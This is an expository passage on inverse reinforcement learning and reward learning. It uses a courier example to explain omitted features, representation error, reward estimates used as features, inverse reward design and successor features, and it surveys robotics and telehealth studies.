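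A missing feature may change how much another feature matters. If the courier minds close passes more in the rain, a single weight for close passes mixes wet and dry days. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a robot for which the effect of distance from the table depends on how heavy the object it carries is. When the paper's method allowed for this kind of dependence, it predicted preferences from little data up to 15% more accurately than the best alternative.

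### Representation error and loss of performance

If the true reward lies outside the span of the features, the observer can at best find the closest reward within the span. The employer's scores for the three routes form the point (2, 3, 1). An observer who uses parcels and a constant can reach only the points on one plane. Linear regression projects the true point perpendicularly onto this plane, giving about (2.57, 2.14, 1.29). The remainder, (−0.57, 0.86, −0.29), is the representation error, which no weight on parcels can remove. An observer who uses close passes and a constant has a different plane and gets (2, 2, 2), with a weight of zero on close passes. Fitting choices instead of scores uses a different measure of closeness, which is why the second observer got a weight of −0.22 from the courier's behaviour. In both cases the estimated reward depends on the features as well as on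 the courier.

The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng give for an apprentice weakens in proportion to the largest representation error. To see why, write the true reward as $w\cdot\phi(s) + \varepsilon(s)$, where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the error in state $s$ and is never larger than $\varepsilon_{\max}$ in size. Suppose the apprentice matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within $\epsilon$, and the weights have length at most 1. The part of the reward that the features express then contributes a loss of at most $\epsilon$. The errors add up to at most $\varepsilon_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ along any trajectory, and they may favour the demonstrator and count against the apprentice, so

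$$V(\pi_E) - V(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ \epsilon + \frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.05 per step can reduce the total discounted reward by up to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total when rewards are at most 1. But an observer can't calculate the bound without knowing the true reward, which they are trying to find.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a teacher who does know the true reward and a learner who sees only some of its features, or some weighted combinations of them. They scale the true weights $w^*$ to length 1 and split them into a part that the learner can see and a part that it can't. The length of the second part is the teaching risk, $\rho$. If the learner matches the teacher exactly on everything it can see, then

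$$|V(\pi_T) - V(\pi_L)| \le \rho\,\|\mu(\pi_T)-\mu(\pi_L)\|,$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_L$ are the teacher's policy and the learner's.

For the courier, $w^*$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and a learner that sees only parcels has a teaching risk of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the courier takes route B every day, the learner can match its three parcels a day by taking route A two days out of three and route C on the third, with an average of 1⅓ close passes. That is worth 1⅔ parcels a day, so the loss is 1⅓, exactly what the formula gives after converting back to parcels. Nobody knows in advance how the learner will match the teacher, so Haug and colleagues' theorem replaces the distance between the two policies with the largest distance between any two. The resulting bound here is 3.6 parcels, which is useless because even the worst route is only 2 parcels worse than the best. Such a bound is informative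 only when the learner can see almost everything that matters to the reward.

Haug and colleagues also show that a teacher's best behaviour may teach such a learner poorly. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher hurries to the right-hand end, the learner can match the teacher's time in the middle by hurrying to the left-hand end, which is the worst thing to do. A teacher who stays near the middle earns less but limits how badly the learner can do.

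### Experiments with missing and irrelevant features

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people care about something that a robot has no feature for. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee and tried to keep it away from their own bodies. The robot's features included distance from the table and from a laptop, but not from the person. The robot estimated the weights together with the demonstrator's reliability, the parameter called $\alpha$ in Bayesian IRL. If no weights explain what a person does, the estimate of $\alpha$ comes out low, which is a sign that the robot should not trust any of them.

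This worked when the movements that kept the cup away from the person were unrelated to the laptop. From another starting position, some of the movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence from one of them that the person was protecting the laptop. The same problem arose with the two routes that gave a parcel a weight of 2. Although a poor fit is a sign that a feature is missing, the list can be incomplete even when the fit is good.

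Even a feature for the right thing may not be enough. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot added up the cup's distances from the table along the path. That sum is lowest if the arm drops at once and stays down. Most people lowered the arm gradually, so they seemed to demonstrate the preference poorly, even though they were showing it clearly. The robot couldn't reliably infer the preference from one demonstration, but it could from all twelve together.

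In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. A standard learner treats every push as evidence about the features it has. When someone turns the cup upright and the learner has no feature for the cup's angle, it may instead change the weight on distance from the table. The version that estimated reliability came significantly closer to the desired movement in tasks where the relevant feature was missing. It did no worse where the feature was present, so estimating reliability seems to do little harm, at least with the few features Bobu and colleagues used.

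Benac and colleagues also look for signs of missing information. They assume that the experts in the data chose nearly optimally, then find the smallest adjustment to the reward in each trajectory that would make the experts' actions look optimal. To make the size of the adjustment meaningful, they restrict how the hidden quantity enters the reward, because otherwise an arbitrarily small quantity could explain anything if its weight were large enough. In their tests, the adjustment grew as they hid more information, but hiding unimportant features had little effect. If the experts made mistakes, the method would treat those as missing information too.

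Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much a hidden feature can damage an apprentice. They trained neural networks, which are more flexible than weighted sums, to predict which of two simulated robot trajectories had the higher true reward, and then trained a robot to maximise the predicted reward. In one task, the robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. It succeeded 97% of the time when the network's input included everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when the input left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, because the network had put too much weight on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though its input also left out the food.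 So an observer may need some information to learn what an agent should do, even if the agent can do it without that information.

A learned reward can fail even when the network sees every relevant feature. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, such a network trained on more than 52,000 comparisons and judged 96.6% of new ones correctly. A robot trained on the learned reward reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. The first robot had learned to spin its arm very fast, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. This happened even though a known reward function generated the comparisons, which made the conditions easier in one respect. Accuracy on trajectories like those already seen is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

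### Do patients prefer telehealth?

Researchers also read weights directly as preferences. Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an immunology clinic in Brisbane that saw some patients in person and others by video call. They fitted a maximum entropy model to 1,026 courses of treatment. In the model a patient has either an in-person or a video appointment coming up, and either attends it or misses it. The patient then gets another appointment or leaves the clinic. The features are indicators for the five possible states, and every weight has to lie between −1 and 1:

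| State | Weight, all patients |
|---|---|
| In-person appointment | −0.76 |
| Video appointment | −0.71 |
| Discharged | 0.95 |
| Admitted to hospital | −0.63 |
| Removed from the list, for example for missing appointments | −0.98 |

Snoswell and colleagues interpret the 0.05 difference between the first two weights as a statistically significant preference for telehealth. But the clinic decides what kind of appointment a patient gets. The experts who estimated the model's transition probabilities put the chance that a patient switches from one kind to the other at 1 in 1,000 after attending an appointment and 1 in 10,000 after missing one. Patients could do almost nothing to get a video call, so the weights mostly compare two groups of patients who behaved slightly differently.

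The difference may come entirely from events that the patients don't control, because the weights in this version of maximum entropy also change how often the model predicts those events. If the clinic booked more video appointments than the experts' figures imply, the fit would tend to raise the weight on video to account for them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a similar risk, that a learned reward will absorb constraints and selection effects when the model leaves out the states that explain them. How far a patient lives from the hospital could be one such state.

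The last three weights apply to the states in which treatment can end. Every completed course of treatment ends in exactly one of them, so adding the same number to all three weights changes every utility by almost the same amount (the discount factor is 0.999). Weights of −0.05, −1.63 and −1.98 would fit just as well. The positive weight on discharge results from the limits on the weights. The negative weights on appointments have more support in the data, because the number of appointments per patient varied from 1 to 13, but they also depend on the experts' estimates of how often patients leave.

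Private patients showed the strongest apparent preference for telehealth, a difference of 0.71, but there were only eight of them, and Snoswell and colleagues advise caution about groups this small. Their model also predicts that patients are about 2% more likely to miss a video appointment than an in-person one. This is hard to reconcile with a preference for video and, as they acknowledge, disagrees with an earlier analysis of the same data. A separate survey they cite gives better support because it asked patients which kind of appointment they would choose, a choice the clinic's records don't contain. Those patients generally favoured telehealth.

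### When a partial list of features is enough

No observer can list everything that an agent might care about. Longer lists also need more varied behaviour, and irrelevant features can hurt performance. In the reaching task, the robot performed better as Tien and colleagues removed more of the irrelevant features. So it can be right to leave features out on purpose, especially when the observer has few demonstrations and good reason to think that the omitted features don't matter.

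The courier's parcel weight of 0.28 is an example of a fitted weight that should not be read as a preference. Leaving out close passes distorted it so much because the courier cares about them, they differ between the routes, and they tend to come with parcels. If either of the first two conditions had failed, the parcel weight would have been right. If only the third had failed, the weight would have been somewhat too small but would still have shown that the courier likes parcels. An observer who knows the streets can often check the last two conditions without knowing anything about the courier's preferences. If all three hold, the observer should either measure the omitted feature or not present the weight as a preference. The model may still be useful for predicting the recorded feature under the same circumstances, since the fit matches that feature's average.

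An observer who can set the choices can do better by keeping the missing feature equal across the options. Suppose the employer offers the courier pairs of routes with equal numbers of close passes but different numbers of parcels. The courier's choices then give the correct parcel weight, even though the model leaves out pedestrians.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also focuses on a few features. People who teach a robot by demonstration can't pay attention to everything at once, so the weights inferred for the features they neglect are misleading. Merker and colleagues identify these features, discard what the demonstrations implied about their weights, and keep the rest. They then ask the person to choose between pairs of movements. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method, which starts from everything the demonstrations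 implied.

They also tell the person which features to concentrate on, and the model then assumes that the person ignores all the others, so a choice between two movements that match on the chosen features provides no information. In a study with real users, the explanations and the corrected starting point each significantly improved the learned reward. But people can't always ignore things on request. If one of two movements carries a knife past a hot stove, a person told to think only about the distance to other people may still choose the other movement to avoid the stove. The robot would then attribute the stove's effect to distance, just as the observer who recorded only parcels attributed the effect of pedestrians to parcels.

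## Using one known reward estimate as a feature

An observer often has some estimate of the reward before watching anyone. An employer may publish a pay scale, a video game shows a score, and an earlier study may have fitted a reward function to other data. Such a known reward estimate, written $\hat r$, can join the list of features. The demonstrator's utility is then

$$U = w_0\,\hat r + w_1\phi_1 + \dots + w_k\phi_k,$$

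where $\hat r$ and the $\phi_i$ are totals over a whole course of behaviour. The methods for estimating weights still work, because none of them depends on where a feature comes from.

The weights become harder to interpret, though, because the same weights reflect two kinds of departure from $\hat r$. A demonstrator may depart from it because it cares about something else, or because $\hat r$ is a poor estimate of the reward the demonstrator actually receives.

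### Reading the weights

Suppose the observer believes that the courier earns one unit of pay per parcel, so $\hat r$ is 4, 3 and 1 on routes A, B and C. A courier who wants only pay has a positive $w_0$ and no weight on close passes. If $w_0$ is zero, the estimate doesn't help explain the courier's choices once the other features are included. If $w_0$ is negative, the courier tends to avoid routes where $\hat r$ is high.

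As with any weight, the size of $w_0$ means little by itself. The ratio $w_i/w_0$ gives the value of one unit of feature $i$ in units of pay. With weights of 1 on pay and −1 on close passes, the courier would give up one unit of pay to avoid a close pass.

The other weights measure how much the demonstrator's view of each feature differs from what $\hat r$ already includes. Suppose the pay scale already deducts half a unit for each close pass, so that $\hat r$ is 3, 3 and 1. A weight of −0.5 on close passes is then enough to give the routes utilities of 2, 3 and 1. A weight of zero would mean that the courier minds close passes exactly as much as the pay scale penalises them, not that the courier doesn't mind them.

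Because $w_0$ multiplies the whole estimate, it can't correct one part and leave the rest unchanged, or make a linear estimate nonlinear. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) mentions an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero otherwise. If it gets out, the second coin adds 0.69 and the eleventh less than 0.1. But if $\hat r$ counts coins, $w_0\hat r$ gives every coin the same value, whether or not the agent gets out.

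### When the estimate enlarges the span

If no weighted sum of the other features equals $\hat r$, adding $\hat r$ as a feature enlarges the span by one dimension. The estimate needs only one new weight, even if it took years to develop or is a neural network with millions of parameters. The observer can therefore add a lot of detail without needing much more behaviour to learn from, but has to accept or reject that detail as a whole.

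If $\hat r$ already lies in the span, the observer can't express any new rewards by adding it. With parcels on the list and pay of one unit per parcel, behaviour determines only the sum of the two weights, as with any pair of collinear features. Adding $\hat r$ can still change the answer if the fitting method penalises large weights. Suppose $\hat r = c\cdot\phi$, and let $u$ be the combined weights on the original features, including the part that comes through $\hat r$. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, the cheapest way to produce $u$ costs

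$$\min_{w_0}\big[\,w_0^2 + \|u - w_0c\|^2\,\big] = \|u\|^2 - \frac{(c\cdot u)^2}{1+\|c\|^2}.$$

Without $\hat r$ the penalty would be $\|u\|^2$. If an earlier study found that a close pass cancels one parcel, then $c = (1,-1)$. Combined weights of 1 and −1 now have a penalty of 2/3 instead of 2, while weights of 1 and 1 still have a penalty of 2. The fit therefore favours rewards that resemble $\hat r$, but it favours the opposite of $\hat r$ just as strongly, because weights of −1 and 1 also have a penalty of 2/3. An observer who trusts the estimate would need to express that separately, for instance by requiring $w_0$ to be positive.

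### A bonus the observer can't see

Now suppose that route A carries a bonus of one unit that the observer doesn't know about. True pay is 5, 3 and 1, and the observer's estimate is still 4, 3 and 1. The courier's true weights are 1 on pay and −1.5 on close passes. The observer fits weights of 1 and −1:

| Route | Estimated pay | True pay | Close passes | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
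| A | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (new) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The fitted utilities of the three original routes are exactly right, and the observer can correctly predict what the courier will do when roadworks close route B. But the fitted penalty for a close pass is a third too small, because the unseen bonus offsets part of the courier's dislike of close passes.

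The mistake becomes apparent when route D opens, with 4 parcels, 2 close passes and no bonus. The observer expects D to be as good as A and better than C, but the courier values C and D equally. If only C and D are open, maximum entropy with the fitted weights predicts that the courier will take D on 73% of days, while the courier actually takes it on 50%.

To see where an error in $\hat r$ goes, write the true reward as $r = \hat r + e$. A demonstrator with weight $w_0$ on the true reward has utility

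$$U = w_0\hat r + \sum_i w_i\phi_i + w_0e.$$

If the error equals $\sum_i b_i\phi_i$ on the routes the observer has seen, then the fitted weight on feature $i$ is $w_i + w_0b_i$. Here the error is 1 on route A and 0 elsewhere, which is half the number of close passes, so the fitted weight on close passes is $-1.5 + 0.5 = -1$. This is omitted-variable bias, with the error in the estimate as the omitted variable. An error proportional to $\hat r$ does less harm, since it changes only $w_0$. If the observer's pay figures are all half the true values, $w_0$ doubles and every prediction stays the same.

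An error that resembles neither $\hat r$ nor any feature worsens the fit, which the observer can notice. Three routes are too few to reveal such an error, because they give only two differences in utility, and the two weights can match any two differences. The perfect fit was therefore no evidence for the estimate. With all four routes open, the courier takes A on 22% of days and D on 8%. The two routes have the same estimated pay and the same number of close passes, so no weights on those features can explain the difference. To check an estimate, an observer needs choices in which the estimate's likely errors don't rise and fall with the other features.

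An error in the estimate weakens the apprentice's guarantee in the same way as any other representation error. If the estimate is off by at most $\delta$ per step and the other features are complete, the representation error is at most $|w_0|\delta$. An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations can lose up to an extra $2|w_0|\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $w_0 = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra loss is at most 1. So if the demonstrator gives the estimate little weight, it can be quite inaccurate without making the apprentice perform much worse in the original environment.

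### Few methods use an estimate this way

Little published work appears to use a reward estimate directly as a feature. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis come close by separating the rewards an environment gives an agent from the agent's own preferences and assuming the two are related, but they treat the rewards as hidden and infer them from a prior. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, use a weighted sum of features with a flat prior over the weights, and none of their features is a known reward.

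The closest match comes from robotics. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

$$r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The first term is a reward the designer starts with, and the second is a correction learned by a neural network that takes the value of $r^0$ as one of its inputs. If the correction were a weighted sum $a\,r^0 + w\cdot\phi$, the total would be $(1+a)\,r^0 + w\cdot\phi$, which is the formula for $U$ with $w_0 = 1+a$. A neural network can also adjust $r^0$ more in some situations than in others.

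The method learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A teacher sees two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The program then fits the correction so that preferred clips tend to have higher total reward. In most tests, the teacher was a script with access to the true reward. Cao and colleagues tried three sources for $r^0$: a simple formula such as the distance from the gripper to the object, a reward function written by a language model, and a reward learned from demonstrations by IRL.

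On two simulated tasks, robots trained on $r^0$ alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and with the correction they reached 100%. Keeping the estimate as a separate term also worked better than retraining it. When Cao and colleagues continued training an IRL-learned reward network with comparisons, success in pressing a button stalled at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept the learned reward fixed and learned a correction.

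They also tested the method with a bad estimate by reversing the sign of $r^0$. The robot still reached 100%, and Cao and colleagues explain that the correction had learned to link low values of $r^0$ with preferred behaviour. A free weight could do the same by becoming negative. However, their correction can reverse the order of two steps only if the steps' values of $r^0$ differ by less than 2, because they rescale $r^0$ to have a standard deviation of about 1 and keep the correction between −1 and 1.

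Errors in the comparisons were a bigger problem than errors in the estimate. With 10% of the teacher's answers wrong, success at the button task was 98.8% using the simple formula and 16.0% with no estimate. With 15% wrong, these fell to 46.0% and 2.3%. So a rough estimate helps a lot when feedback is unreliable, but the feedback must still be mostly correct to fix what the estimate gets wrong. A small test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons also favoured the method, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary human judgement because the volunteers could see each clip's total reward.

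### A fixed term and an unknown remainder

An observer who trusts the estimate more can fix its weight at 1 and learn only what it leaves out. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who performs many tasks and whose reward in each one is

$$Y = \theta_* + R.$$

The agent knows $R$, the reward for the current task, and $\theta_*$ is what the person cares about in every task. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward parallel parking, while $\theta_*$ would include courtesy, such as not boxing in the car behind.

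A known $R$ removes IRL's ambiguity about the scale of the reward. Doubling a reward normally has no effect on behaviour, but doubling $\theta_*$ while $R$ stays fixed changes how much courtesy matters compared with parking, which will change behaviour in some task. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of $\theta_*$ lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by the same constant in every state.

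If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta_*$ by binary search. In each state, the person may either stay or move to a reference state where the reward is always 0. Staying shows that $\theta_*(s) + R(s)$ is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. Each choice halves the range of possible values for $\theta_*(s)$, and the agent adjusts $R(s)$ before the next one. The agent can run this search in every state at once, so if the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

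An employer could run the same search on the courier by varying a bonus on route A. Suppose there is no hidden bonus, the courier gives pay a weight of 1, and the penalty for a close pass is between 0 and 5 units. A courier whose true penalty is 1.5 takes route A for a bonus of 4, refuses it for 1.5 and takes it for 2.75. These three choices narrow the possible penalty to between 1.25 and 1.875.

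The search depends entirely on the known term being correct. If route A has a hidden bonus of one unit, the courier switches to A when the employer offers 1 instead of 2. The observer's estimate then converges on a penalty of 1, and further offers only make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

Usually nobody can arrange tasks so conveniently, so Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the values of $\theta_*$ still under consideration, and plans as if its centre were correct. After each mistake, the demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. The volume shrinks by at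 least a fixed factor each time, but values very close to the truth always survive, so the mistakes must eventually stop. With $d$ unknown weights there can be at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

of them. For two features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, on a scale where features and weights are at most 1 in size, that is 48 mistakes. For 100 features it is about 121,000, which would try anyone's patience. Amin and colleagues also prove that the worst case can't grow more slowly than $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so some dependence on the number of features is unavoidable.

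Even with this guarantee about its mistakes, the agent may never learn $\theta_*$. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever without learning anything more. Changing $R$ also doesn't help the agent learn the weight of a feature that has the same total under every available policy.

Fixing the weight at 1 also assumes a particular level of randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The second courier's maximum entropy weights were 0.5 on parcels and −0.5 on close passes. If pay really is one unit per parcel, a close pass is as bad for this courier as losing one unit of pay. But if the observer fixes the weight on pay at 1 and fits only the weight on close passes, the estimated penalty is 0.84, because it has to compensate for a level of randomness that doesn't match the courier's. Fitting the weight on pay as well avoids this problem.

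### The centre of a prior

In Bayesian IRL, the estimate can be the reward that the observer considers most likely at the start. With a normal distribution around it, the most probable reward after seeing the data $D$ is the one that maximises

$$\log P(D\mid r) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|r-\hat r\|^2.$$

The formula penalizes the observer for moving away from $\hat r$, and $\sigma$ sets how steep the penalty is. Cao and colleagues derive their method from this formula, but in practice they replace the penalty with the limits on the correction. Unlike a free weight, this prior makes $\hat r$ more plausible than its opposite.

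In the example of the courier's 200 days of varied behaviour, the observer starts out believing that the courier wants only pay, but allows for some weight on close passes. If the prior on that weight has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate after 200 days is −0.99, almost the maximum entropy answer of −1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the estimate only reaches −0.63, because the observer was too sure of $\hat r$ for 200 days of evidence to correct the error.

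More data would eventually overcome a narrow prior, but only for combinations of weights that behaviour can determine. Suppose the observer suspects that the estimated pay on route A is wrong and adds an unknown correction $b$ to it. If $p$ is the weight on a close pass, the courier's choices among the original routes determine only that $2p + b = -2$. If $p$ and $b$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimates are $p = -0.8$ and $b = -0.4$. The true values are $p = -1.5$ and $b = 1$, so the observer believes that route A pays less than the original estimate when it actually pays more.

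The predicted utility of route D is 2.4, which is further from the true value of 1 than the free-weight prediction of 2. But the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the observer knows it is uncertain. An observer who fitted two weights saw a perfect match and had no indication that the prediction might be wrong.

A reward estimate can influence the result even if it doesn't appear in the formula. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and found that its starting point mattered most. They had to start its random walk from the reward found by Ng and Russell's linear program, and the walk improved on that reward only slightly, though consistently. Their own sampler produced policies that beat the demonstrator's, so the data contained more information than Ramachandran and Amir's method had extracted.

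### Evidence of what a designer wanted

The estimate may also be a reward function that somebody wrote for a machine. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such a function as evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that the designer tested it in a particular training environment $\tilde M$ and tended to choose a function that produced good behaviour there. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ the weights the designer really had in mind, then

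$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the list of feature totals that a robot collects in $\tilde M$ when it plans with $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing $\tilde w$. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over $w^*$.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot and can choose between "pay" and "pay minus 2 for each close pass". The designer's true penalty for a close pass is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the designer tested the robot only on routes B and C, both functions would have sent it along B, so choosing "pay" leaves the two penalties equally likely. If route A was also open, "pay" would have sent the robot past two pedestrians, and a designer who minds close passes would probably have written the other function. Choosing "pay" then raises the probability that the true penalty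 is 0 from 50% to 94%, with $\beta = 1$.

The estimate therefore matters only through the behaviour it recommended during testing, so the designer's function can leave out things the designer cares about. When the estimate is used as a feature, by contrast, the observer relies on the value of $\hat r$ on every new route. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward may lie outside the set of functions from which the designer chose.

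To compute the probabilities above exactly, the observer has to work out how the robot would have behaved under every reward function that the designer might have written. This takes too long in most problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of these functions or use a shortcut based on maximum entropy IRL. In the shortcut, the observer computes the feature totals $\tilde\phi$ and pretends that the designer gave $\beta$ demonstrations with those totals.

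The test used a grid in which a robot had to reach a target. The training grids contained dirt and grass, and the designer preferred dirt. The test grids also contained lava on 5% of the squares, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that optimized the reward exactly as written often drove through the lava. The alternative robot was designed to account for the fact that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. It chose routes that would do well even if that weight was very negative, so it mostly avoided the lava.

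In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still helped when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since it was then fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They also assume a simple kind of designer error, so a designer who consistently overlooks something could mislead the robot.

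A designer can write a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these as independent pieces of evidence about one true reward, so that the robot can multiply their probabilities. This is reasonable if the designer's mistakes differ between environments, but additional rewards help little if the designer makes the same mistake every time, such as forgetting pedestrians.

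### Adding preferences inferred from a room

A written reward usually specifies what to achieve and leaves out what to avoid. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer what to avoid from the state of a robot's surroundings when it starts work. If a vase is unbroken in a room where a woman called Alice has been walking around, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

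Their method applies a version of maximum entropy IRL to a single state, $s_0$. The robot considers the paths that Alice might have taken before it arrived, and looks for the weights that make it most likely that she would have left the room as it is. It then adds these weights to the ones in its instructions:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

This has the same form as $U$, with the specified reward as $\hat r$ and $\lambda$ as $w_0$. But Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by hand, both for their method and for the methods they compared it with, rather than inferring it from what Alice did. As with any maximum entropy fit, the scale of $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ partly reflects how consistently she is assumed to act, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one person may not suit another.

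The experiments used small grid worlds with hand-coded features. In the first, the robot was instructed to reach a purple door, with no instruction about the vase in the way. A robot that followed only the instructions broke the vase, while one that used the combined reward walked round it. A rival method, which penalised every change to the room, also saved the vase, but when the room contained a toy train running on a track, the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The combined reward contained no preference about where the train should be, because such a preference didn't help to explain the state of the room.

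The method can also infer tasks. The robot started picking apples after seeing two apples in a basket near some trees, although its instructions gave no reward for anything. In another world, where one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, the robot correctly inferred that it should put the other battery in the train. It couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or just disliked batteries, but both explanations led to the same action.

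When the robot knew where Alice had started, it failed if the vase stood far from any path she would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked over it. Not knowing where she had started happened to help, because the robot then considered paths that would have broken the vase, and so avoided the vase. The result also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it believes she took 100 steps to collect two apples, it concludes that apples hardly matter to her.

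Adding the two rewards can cause problems even when both estimates are good. Alice's reward tends to favour the room as it is, while people usually instruct the robot to change something. Her reward may also include her own errand, such as going to the black door, which the robot has no reason to repeat. Shah and colleagues suggest separating her errands from her standing preferences, perhaps by comparing several people who use the same room for different purposes, and adding only the preferences.

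*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead treats the room's state as a choice people made among all its possible states. The robot could then treat the instructions as a choice too, as in inverse reward design, and multiply the two probabilities. It would no longer need $\lambda$ but would need to know how carefully Alice keeps her room and how carefully she writes instructions. Shah and colleagues also suggest that when the two rewards conflict, the robot could tell Alice and ask her what she wants.

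## Rewards of earlier tasks as a set of features

An observer may know several rewards instead of one. For example, a delivery robot that has learned to carry parcels, keep out of people's way and recharge itself has three reward functions before it watches any demonstrations. These can replace the hand-chosen features, so that a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r = w_1r_1 + \dots + w_nr_n$. The earlier tasks are then called the base tasks.

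Most of the theory comes from research on transfer, where an agent uses what it learned in some tasks to do better in others. The tasks share the same states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards. The agent usually receives the new reward directly instead of inferring it from demonstrations, but the range of rewards that the features can express matters just as much here as in inverse reinforcement learning.

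### Successor features

The feature expectations of a policy are its totals from the start of the task. Successor features are the same totals for every state $s$ and first action $a$, if the agent follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one feature for each room, suppose the mouse starts in the left room, crosses at once to the right and stays there. Its discounted feature totals are then 1 for the left room and 9 for the right. If it stays on the left for one more step before crossing, they are 1.9 and 8.1.

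The value of an action is the weighted sum $Q^\pi(s,a) = w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$. With weights of −1 and 1, crossing at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.2. If the reward changes to 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, the same feature totals $\psi^\pi$ give values of 1 and 1.9. The agent can therefore evaluate an old policy on a new task as soon as it knows the new weights, without running the policy again.

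According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Dayan introduced the idea in 1993 as a generalisation of the value function. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended it to features and added a way to combine old policies.

### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose the agent has policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ from earlier tasks and has computed their values on a new one. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is the rule

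$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy from every state.

It can also be better than all of them. Suppose a courier knows two policies. One takes four parcels to a block of flats in the north and then goes home, and the other takes three to a block in the south. With a discount factor close to 1 and a reward of 1 for every parcel delivered, the policies are worth about 4 and 3, so the courier heads north. After that delivery, the northern policy would earn nothing more, while the southern one is still worth about 3, so the courier goes south. The courier earns about 7 in total without learning a new policy.

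The rule values each action as if the agent would follow a single old policy from then on, so it can miss a good plan that no old policy would finish.

### Why base rewards can replace features

An agent needs a set of features before it can compute successor features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues assumed that suitable features existed and estimated them from the rewards of several base tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) showed that the rewards themselves can serve as the features.

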